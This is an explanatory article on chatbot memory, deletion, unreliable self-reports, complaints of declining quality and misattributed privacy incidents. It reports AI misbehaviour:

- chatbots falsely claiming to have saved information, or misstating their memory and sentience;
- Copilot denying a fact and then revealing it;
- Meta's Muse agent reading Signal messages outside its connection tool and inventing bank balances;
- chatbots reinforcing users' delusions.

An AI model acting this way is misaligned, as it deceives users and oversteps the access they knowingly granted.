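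The Gemini example shows how related messages can keep information available after a user deletes it. A user wrote "I live in Paris", then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user then deleted the messages that named Paris, but the chat still contained an answer about swimming in the Seine and another recommending the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application that gave a preferred city, Gemini wrote "Paris".

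Ohrimenko therefore argues that deleting a message should also delete everything the system wrote with that message in view. If *m* is the message, the full set to delete is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} together with Dep(*m′*) for every reply *m′* that had *m* in its context

The definition refers to itself because a message can influence later replies through the replies in between. Suppose the model receives only the five most recent messages. "I live in Paris" soon drops out, but a reply that mentions the Seine may remain, and the next reply can repeat the clue, keeping it available after the Seine reply drops out too.

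In an ordinary chat, where each reply draws on everything before it, this rule would delete nearly everything after the first mention of Paris. Ohrimenko's system avoids this by giving the model only the few earlier messages most relevant to each question and recording which ones it used. After deletion, it answered 2.5% of the questions about the removed facts, close to the score without memory, and it still answered questions about the other facts. Searching for similar wording and deleting the matches could remove as much, but it also deleted so many other messages that the model could answer only 26% of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep. Ohrimenko's system can still miss a clue that the user typed separately, such as "I usually run next to river Seine".

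*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that store information in several layers. After the researchers deleted the original record, a single direct question still recovered the fact in about two-thirds of cases, compared with none in a system with only one layer.

*FORGETMENOT* also deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail again. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 27% of its answers, Copilot in 24%, Replika in 13%, Claude in 0.6% and Gemini in none. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete a chat, so the ChatGPT result doesn't show that the information is kept permanently. Copilot's results were also inconsistent, as it gave the right detail only 1.9% of the time after deletion in the accounts that had received the pasted documents.

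If a deleted fact comes back, the system has kept it somewhere, but its failure to reappear is much weaker evidence that it was deleted. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, points out that an assistant can stop repeating a fact without removing it from memory. In *FORGETMENOT*, Copilot denied having an invented person's birth date when the researchers asked for it directly, then supplied it when they reworded the request.

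### Asking the chatbot about itself

The way a chatbot answers questions about itself helps explain these denials and false assurances. It writes a plausible reply from its training data and the context window. It can't look up what the company has stored unless the product adds the relevant records or instructions. Its training data may also describe an older version of the product. When Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out of the new memory, it couldn't tell him.

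A chatbot can be right about itself when the relevant information is in its context window. ChatGPT correctly explained that it had added the "Half Moon Bay" sign partly because Willison had mentioned being there before. His printed summary was useful because the model was copying text from its context window, though it could still have left something out or made something up.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested chatbots' promises about the future with requests such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." They used four small, openly available models that had no memory feature and no information about whether they had one. Of the answers to memory requests, 82% contained a false promise or a claim to have saved something. When the researchers added a memory tool, 10.4% of answers across all types of request still contained a claim that a preference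 "has been saved" when the model hadn't used the tool.

A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better. Without tools, it failed on 4.4% of all requests, and none of its replies falsely reported that it had done something. These results may be slightly too favorable because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the responses. Users of the best chatbots are therefore less likely to get an empty promise than users of a customer-service bot built on a small model.

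Research on other kinds of self-description supports this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, so the models seemed to be using general ideas about AI. They also described themselves too favourably. The study didn't ask about memory, but models that describe themselves in generic terms could easily do the same when asked about memory. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that training can make self-reports more accurate, but doesn't treat this as direct evidence that models gain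 special access to the causes of their answers.

People can get their folk theories from such answers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a conversation in which a user asked for something from an earlier session and the chatbot replied that "each interaction with me is stateless". That was a helpful correction if the product had no memory, but someone who applies it to today's ChatGPT will be wrong. Chatbots answer questions about their training just as confidently. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) asked four chatbots about fairness, and all four replied that developers had filtered their training data to reduce bias, which a user can't check from inside the chat.

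*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extreme examples, from a study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All of them had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Some users developed rituals and coded messages to carry the memory of "their" chatbot into a new session. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations. The chatbot replied that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

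The ritual may well have seemed to work, because a model given a description of a personality will write in that style for as long as the description stays in its context window. The chatbot gave the user a false explanation for a real effect. These 19 people are not typical users, but someone who pastes in a favourite set of instructions and feels that the chatbot "remembers" them is seeing the same effect.

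### Everything, nothing and deleted

Even in conversations where ChatGPT saved a memory, only about 9% of users' messages led to one (2,050 of 22,971), so the belief that a chatbot remembers everything is wrong about saved memories. The belief is closer to the truth for chat logs, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it studied train on users' chats.

Telling people that a chatbot remembers nothing used to be good advice. In 2024, Willison wrote an article explaining that ChatGPT didn't remember everything people told it, because so many assumed it did. A year later, he said this was no longer true for paying users. That advice still holds for a model's weights and for products with memory turned off.

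The belief that deleting something removes it is true for some kinds of information in some products. Lin suggests asking where a piece of information is stored and under what policy, instead of whether the model remembers it. Someone who deletes the one message that names their city may leave five others that reveal it. Someone who deletes everything from Claude, and finds two days later that none of it appears in Claude's answers, could reasonably expect the same of ChatGPT and be wrong.

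## Complaints that a chatbot has got worse

A researcher can plant a fact in a chatbot, delete it and see whether it comes back. The complaint that a chatbot has got worse is harder to check. Few users keep their old questions and answers, and a new answer to an old question would vary anyway. People have made this complaint about almost every popular chatbot, and it could have several causes:

- Deliberate downgrading: the company knowingly gives some users weaker answers, perhaps to save computing power, and hides it.
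- An unintended fault: a bug spoils some answers.
- A changed default: the company alters a setting, such as how long the model works on a problem, and some users get worse results.
- Rising standards: the product stays the same, but its users become harder to please.

Companies do sometimes secretly downgrade a chatbot, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only about 0.03% of traffic.

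### Harsher votes on unchanged models

To find out whether standards rise, researchers need people to judge the same product over a long period without knowing which product it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, met these conditions. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models, and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

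The study, published in November 2026, covers 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of frozen models. The researchers counted a model as frozen if its developer had published it as a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4-0314, or had released a single set of weights. They left out model names that could refer to a changing model.

They describe each vote with a simple rule. Let *qa* and *qb* be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and let *r* be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

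max(*qa*, *qb*) < *r*

which means that even the better answer isn't good enough. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter who will accept a 5 picks the first answer. If the same voter later insists on a 7, they reject both, although they still think the first is better. A voter who has learned to spot mistakes might instead mark the answers down to 4 and 2, and reject them for that reason. The vote looks the same in both cases, so the researchers use "pickier" for either change.

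For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. The researchers measured each pair against its own baseline, so the arrival of better models on the site could not distort the result. The standard error was 0.18 points, which gives a plausible range of about 1.4 to 2.1 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

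People kept preferring the same models in 2024. When voters picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. If one company's model had deteriorated, it should have started losing more often to unchanged rivals. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share of wins fell by up to 9.4 points, but far fewer people were voting then.

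Fussier newcomers may have replaced the site's early enthusiasts, which can't fully explain the rise in rejections. Among 24,508 voters tracked for at least a month, the share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one round didn't make people harsher in the next, so standards seem to rise gradually with experience. However, each "voter" is an internet address, which a family or an office might share.

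Harder questions are another possible cause. The rise was smaller but still clear, at 1.30 points a month, for simple English prompts with no follow-up. However, the voting records don't include the prompts, and the features that the researchers could control for, such as language and difficulty ratings, explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. People may therefore have asked harder questions in ways that the ratings don't reflect.

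A company can also give a frozen model a new system prompt, which might explain the rise in rejections. But rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month among models whose answers stayed about the same length, which is some evidence against prompt changes as the cause. The trend was also similar across models, and 17 of the 18 tested individually drew significantly more rejections over time. Their average rise was 1.40 points a month, but it fell to 0.19 when Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models. A company that watched only the ratings of its own unchanged model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

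People who vote on Chatbot Arena choose to spend time comparing AI models, so their standards may rise faster or slower than those of ordinary users. The votes also can't show whether standards have kept rising since August 2024. The researchers suspect that better models raised people's expectations, but they didn't know what other AI the voters had used. The models on the site improved at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit the data too.

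A rise of 1.71 points a month, or about 0.4 points a week, could make complaints more common from one year to the next, but could hardly cause a sudden wave of them.

### What people post on Reddit

Forum posts cover a longer period, although the products were changing throughout it. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to label posts that discussed only one company's chatbots as positive, neutral or negative. The share of negative posts rose from 27% to 46% for OpenAI and rose more slowly for Google. But it fell from 49% to 27% for Anthropic between late 2023 and late 2025.

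Rising standards alone would have made posts about all three companies more negative. Anthropic's products may have improved faster than its users' expectations rose, and the researchers point to the success of Claude Code, its coding agent. Posts about OpenAI grew steadily more negative in the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Rising standards would have this effect on a product that didn't change, but OpenAI also updated GPT-4 during that time.

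*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts from one Reddit forum. Among 5,568 requests for help, the share about ChatGPT "not working as expected" rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. The researchers take this as a sign that users had formed firmer expectations. However, the share of requests asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, which pushes up the share of everything else. If no request belongs to both groups, reports of problems made up 44% of the remaining requests at the start and 43% at the end. The increase may therefore reflect only a decline in how-to questions.

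Dai and colleagues also warn that posts reflect what people find worth posting about. A forum can fill with complaints because the product has got worse or because people have lost interest in praising it.

### Two versions of GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and OpenAI had denied weakening it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

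Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. The critics tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They concluded that neither was working out the answer. They also criticised a coding test that the June version often failed because it put extra text around its code. The researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

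Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the paper to use 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, barely better than chance. The March version probably did better here than in the critics' test because many of the numbers were divisible by 2 or 5, and it could spot those. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors.

Much of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt told it to think step by step, and the March version wrote out its steps in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version usually just answered "No", and its answers averaged about four characters. Without the instruction, even the March version got 59.6% right. Other results improved between March and June. GPT-3.5, an older model, went from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same test, and GPT-4 got better at questions that required it to combine several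 facts.

The critics distinguish a model's capabilities, which it gains in the long first stage of training, from its behaviour, which developers can alter later at much lower cost. They think the study showed only a change in behaviour, though they accept that this is little comfort to someone whose favourite prompt has stopped working. Users who complained in 2023 could have been right that something had changed, even if GPT-4 was as capable as before. The study gave no evidence that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting that it had.

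### Losing GPT-4o

Sometimes everyone agrees that the model has changed. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o, made on X over nine days. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it, often for work. Some users found GPT-5 less creative, others disliked its manner, and one didn't care whether it was smarter.

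The protesters' theory was largely correct. One protester had named the chatbot Rui and believed it would no longer be Rui without GPT-4o. Memories stored by the product can survive a change of model, but Rui's style also depended on GPT-4o's weights, which GPT-5 doesn't share.

Many people objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Among posts with words such as "forced", the share was 51.6%, but there were only 31 such posts. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters felt but reveal little about other ChatGPT users.

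*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, counted the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Trust and the continuity of a relationship made up 22.55% of them, and adding the model's style and the quality of its answers brings the total to 41.34%. More than half concerned something else, such as fair treatment.

Protesters also called the newer models "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint because its authors knew of no published study that had, and concluded that empathy had not changed. A new model could score as well as the old one on empathy and still feel unfamiliar. One user in Lai's study compared the switch to meeting a new person.

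### Claude's faults in August 2025

In the same month, some Claude users began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three bugs in the systems that run Claude.

The earliest bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer conversations. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to keep each person on the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others had no trouble.

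Another bug, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer.

The last bug affected how Claude chose its words. To find the most probable next words, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method that sometimes left out the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

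According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, the company had dealt with all three causes by September 12. It published the full explanation by September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic admits that its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The complaints were confusing because each bug caused different problems for different people.

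Users who said that Claude had got worse were right. Anthropic says it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", which would mean that users who suspected it of doing so at busy times were wrong. This is only the company's word, though the detail it gives about each bug makes its explanation more believable. Many of the earliest complaints probably had other causes, because the only bug in early August affected fewer than one in a hundred requests to a single model.

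That autumn, OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found no comparable fault. Writing for the Codex team, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that several smaller problems had combined with gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

By mid-April 2026, many programmers were complaining that Claude Code ignored instructions and made more mistakes. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had started editing code before reading enough of it. Many people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was weakening Claude to use less of it. Anthropic denied this, but the suspicion was understandable because the company had recently had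 outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours.

Later that month, Anthropic reported its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which lists three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products.

| What changed | When | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
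| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude was forgetful and repetitive, and usage limits probably ran out faster |
| Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Claude wrote poorer code |

None of this involved new weights. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had a real basis but that the models weren't to blame.

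Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. Models generally give better answers when they reason for longer, but at high effort Claude sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly poorer results at medium effort, but it decided the extra speed was worth it. It announced the change inside the product, and most users kept the new setting even after further notices. People who believed Anthropic had knowingly accepted weaker answers were right. Its motive is harder to establish. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained about how much text the model processed for each task, but processing less text also saves computing power.

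The bug closely matched users' complaints that Claude was forgetful. Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's old reasoning from the context window once, when someone came back after a break. Instead, the software cleared it at every later step, so Claude carried on without any record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete. Laurenzo traced the decline to late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning. A research manager at Microsoft reported sloppy work even at maximum effort, which the lower default effort setting can't explain, though the bug might.

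By then, some customers had lost faith in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies, and that one user who appreciated the explanation still didn't fully trust it.

### Asking the same questions every day

An outsider can also look for changes without relying on complaints. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), an independent researcher put the same questions to chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic every day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots had to score 40 actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, state their confidence and add a short comment. Vasilyev asked everything twice in a row, in new temporary chats. The difference between the two sets of answers showed how much the answers varied by chance.

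Three changes stood out:

- Mistral's comments became roughly three to four times longer on September 27, and its confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale. At first, the only visible sign was that "incognito" mode had a new name. Mistral had described the move to a new system in its release notes.
- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.
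- Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev doesn't know why.

Mistral moved its users over in phases, so two people could have disagreed that month about whether anything had changed, and both been right. The Sonnet result is a rare case in which asking a chatbot about itself helped. The chatbot's answer alone would have been weak evidence, but it changed on the same days as the chatbot's writing.

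The questions have no agreed answers, so the study could detect these changes but not whether they were for the worse. After the switch, Mistral's scores for the presidents' actions varied less by chance and came closer to the other chatbots' scores. Vasilyev picked out the five unusual Opus days after seeing the results, but comparing all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days from then on still gave significant differences on 11 of 12 measures.

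### How much a surge of complaints proves

Suppose that someone sees a surge of complaints and wants to know whether the chatbot has a real fault. All the numbers in this example are invented. Faults occur in 10% of weeks. Complaints surge in 80% of the weeks with a fault and in 30% of the others, perhaps because a popular post has set people looking for problems. The chance that a surge means a fault is then

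(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

The surge is evidence of a fault, since it raises the probability of one from 10% to about 23%. But more than three-quarters of weeks with such a surge have no fault, because weeks without a fault are much more common overall.

Now suppose that someone also gives the chatbot a fixed set of questions with known answers every day. The score drops in 75% of the weeks with a fault and, by chance, in 10% of the others. This is what would happen over 1,000 weeks:

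| | Weeks with a fault | Weeks without a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Complaints surge | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Complaints surge and the score drops | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| Complaints surge and the score holds steady | 20 | 243 | 8% |

The figure rises to 69% if the test score drops and falls to 8% if the score holds steady. This assumes that a surge of complaints doesn't itself make the score more or less likely to drop.

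Complaints would become less informative if users' standards rose. If users became so demanding that complaints surged in half of the weeks without a fault, only about 15% of surges would coincide with a fault. Higher standards wouldn't affect the daily test, because its questions and correct answers stay the same.

However, a poor test can be falsely reassuring. If it caught only 30% of faults, a steady score would lower the estimated chance of a fault from 23% to 19%. Anthropic's tests failed to reproduce the spring 2026 problems at first, so a steady score was weak evidence that Claude Code was working properly.

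The test also has to run on the product people are complaining about. The spring 2026 problems didn't affect Anthropic's API, the service that lets other companies' software use Claude. A daily test run through the API would have shown no drop from those problems, even while Claude Code was deleting its own reasoning.

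## Incident reports that blame the wrong mechanism

People who report a problem with a chatbot usually also say what they think caused it. Someone who finds a stranger's conversation in their ChatGPT history may report that the model learned it from the stranger and passed it on. This explanation can be wrong even if the conversation did appear there. The explanation affects who investigates and what they look for, and a reader who sees that it is wrong may dismiss the whole report.

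### Other people's chat titles

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users found conversations in their history that they had never had. According to the BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories* (2023), one Reddit user's list included the title "Chinese Socialism Development" and conversations in Mandarin. TechSpot's *ChatGPT temporarily shut down after bug exposed users' chat histories* (2023) reported that users wondered whether someone had hacked them or ChatGPT.

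Schneier (2023), in *ChatGPT Privacy Flaw*, blamed the problem on a security flaw, and readers of the post added their own theories. One found it suspicious that it happened just as Google was launching its rival chatbot, Bard. Another thought the history feature had been broken for about a week and that OpenAI had started showing the wrong chats while trying to fix it.

The second reader was closer. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch users' information from a cache, a temporary store that is quicker to read than the main database. A server sent each request over a connection, collected the answer, and reused the connection for somebody else. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. Usually the leftover data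 was the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it was the type the server expected, such as a list of chat titles, and the site displayed it as the second person's own. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had accidentally introduced a change that caused many more cancellations.

The model was not involved in this. Changing a password or opting out of training would not have helped, because only OpenAI and the library's maintainers could fix the fault. OpenAI supplied a patch and added checks that cached data belongs to the user requesting it.

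The BBC's article also mentioned that OpenAI may train on users' chats after removing personal details. That was a separate matter, but a reader could easily have connected the two.

OpenAI's first account was incomplete. The company told Bloomberg that users hadn't been able to open other people's chats. Later that week, it said that some people might have seen the first message of another user's new conversation. The bug might also have revealed payment details, such as the last four digits of a credit card, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI believed that very few of these details had reached anyone. Still, a user who reported seeing more than a title could have been right even though OpenAI's first statement contradicted them.

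### One account, many strangers

Ten months later, a similar incident had a different cause. Chase Whiteside, a ChatGPT user in Brooklyn, came back from a short break to find conversations in his history that he hadn't written. The conversations, which seemed to come from several unrelated people, included usernames and passwords for a pharmacy's prescription portal, details of an unpublished research proposal and some computer code. Whiteside sent screenshots to Ars Technica, which reported that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations, a reasonable guess after the events of March 2023.

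OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had shown Whiteside another user's history, in a statement quoted in Android Authority's *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024). According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024), the company found successful logins to Whiteside's account from Sri Lanka around the time someone there created the conversations. OpenAI thought the account had ended up in a "pool" that an outside service was using to give people free access to ChatGPT, which would explain why the chats seemed to come from different people.

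Whiteside doubted OpenAI's explanation. His password had nine characters, with mixed letters and special characters, and he had used it elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. He also said that the chats had appeared all at once. But he couldn't check, because ChatGPT didn't show users their recent logins. It didn't offer two-factor authentication either. OpenAI's explanation is more likely because the logins match the conversations, but only OpenAI could see the logins.

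If the site had been mixing up accounts, OpenAI would have had to fix the site. After an account takeover, Whiteside had to change his password, which he did, and OpenAI had to give users better ways to protect their accounts. The pharmacy needed new passwords in either case.

Some people rejected the report for a poor reason. A commenter in the forum thread *ChatGPT is leaking passwords from private conversations of its users* argued that the leak would be possible only if OpenAI had trained the model on the passwords, and added that ChatGPT couldn't even remember its own story points within a single Dungeons & Dragons chat. That is a fair argument that the model hadn't learned the passwords, but the strangers' conversations were in Whiteside's history.

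### Shared links in search results

In the summer of 2025, people found other users' ChatGPT conversations through Google. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature* reports that Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the chats didn't directly identify the users, though several contained details that could help identify them.

Users had made their ChatGPT conversations public themselves, often without realising it, though the conversations' appearance in Google search looked like a leak. They could create a link to a conversation and then tick a box to "make this chat discoverable". According to The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search*, the explanation that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches was in a less noticeable line under the box.

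The feature's design seems to have been partly to blame. Willison (2025) concluded that a significant number of users had made private chats searchable by accident. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, on the steps a user had to take, which included ticking the box. But Stuckey also said that the feature gave people too many chances to share things they hadn't meant to, and OpenAI removed it. Users could delete their links, and search engines could drop the pages, but a new password would not have helped.

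A year later, Reddit users found shared Claude conversations in the same way. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counted at least 200. Horne (2026) reported in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that many users had meant to share their chats only with particular people. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. Google said that website owners decide which pages search engines may list. Both companies suggested that users might have posted the links publicly.

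Anthropic could have done more to keep shared Claude chats out of search results. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines not to fetch certain pages. It can also put a "noindex" instruction on a page to ask search engines to leave it out of their results, but a search engine has to fetch the page to see that instruction. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, found that the shared Claude pages had a noindex instruction, but robots.txt blocked Google from fetching them. Google could therefore list an address it had found elsewhere without ever seeing the instruction.

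Opening someone else's link can also expose private chats. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's website that let an attacker steal a logged-in user's private chats if the user opened a specially made shared conversation. A victim could truthfully have said that they had never shared a chat. Researchers, who had tried the attack only on their own test accounts, reported the flaw to OpenAI on October 18, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on October 26.

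Personal details can also leak through a supplier. Someone exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, and the export may have included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer platform. Fox News reported that the data included no chats or passwords. An account holder who later received a scam email that used their name and mentioned OpenAI might well suspect that ChatGPT had revealed their conversations.

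### A justified suspicion about Muse

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can act on a person's phone and computer. Within two months, Meta employees were reporting strange messages from it. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than two dozen internal posts.

*'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) reports the case of an employee who got a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she definitely hadn't given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and a notification can contain the text of a message that the phone has already decrypted. This is a better explanation than others that someone hearing the story might come up with,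 such as Meta breaking Signal's encryption or the employee forgetting that she had connected the app.

Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it used the notification permission. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility settings. In both cases it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps.

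The employee was right that Muse had read a private message without her knowledge. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. The permissions existed, but she didn't remember granting them. Users can withdraw these permissions, but Meta chose the default. Apple changed its operating system that week to give people more control over what agents can use, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading chats on his Mac.

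The cause of some other messages is still unclear. Muse told one employee, who used it for fishing weather and tides, that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it, and feared it was sending him somebody else's balances. Other employees received career advice they hadn't asked for or news of orders they hadn't placed. Roberts said many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations. Reuters couldn't establish whether the information was real.

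An invented balance looks the same as a real one, so the employee couldn't tell from the message whether the figures were another user's or made up. Meta could search its records for the same figures in another user's account. If it found them, it would have to fix the separation between accounts and warn the other customer. If the model had made them up, the message wouldn't have exposed anyone's data, but Meta would still have an agent that invents bank balances.

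### What users taught Tay

The belief that users can change a chatbot for everyone was broadly right about Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness.

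Some of the worst posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay didn't require any learning. Users told Tay to repeat a sentence, and it did so publicly. Microsoft published few technical details, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other posts came from learning. For a single post, the best evidence is the message just before it. If that message contains the same sentence, Tay was probably repeating it. If the sentence turned up later in a reply to someone who hadn't mentioned it, learning would be a better explanation. Microsoft had to fix both problems, but a filter on the "repeat" function would have fixed only the repetition.

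Tay is a poor guide to a chatbot with frozen weights, but companies have had similar fears about ChatGPT. According to press reports from 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Samsung later restricted its staff's use of such tools. The company worried that other users might see the code and that the code would be hard to retrieve from outside servers. Ars Technica mentions that Apple and other companies also restricted ChatGPT because of possible leaks.

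The Samsung engineers disclosed the code to OpenAI when they submitted it to ChatGPT, but the reports didn't describe ChatGPT giving it to anyone else. A manager who worried only about the model repeating the code might think that opting out of training solved the problem, although the code would still be in OpenAI's chat logs. Samsung's restriction dealt with both concerns.

### Chatbots that seem to wake up

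Some people come to believe that a chatbot has become conscious while talking to them, or that their conversations have changed it for everyone. In many of their reports, they correctly note that the chatbot began to write differently.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's beliefs. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings makes models more agreeable. Suppose a user wonders whether the chatbot is hiding a real self, and the chatbot replies as if it is, in fluent and confident prose. The user becomes more certain and writes more openly about the hidden self. Those messages go into the context window and push the next reply further in the same direction.

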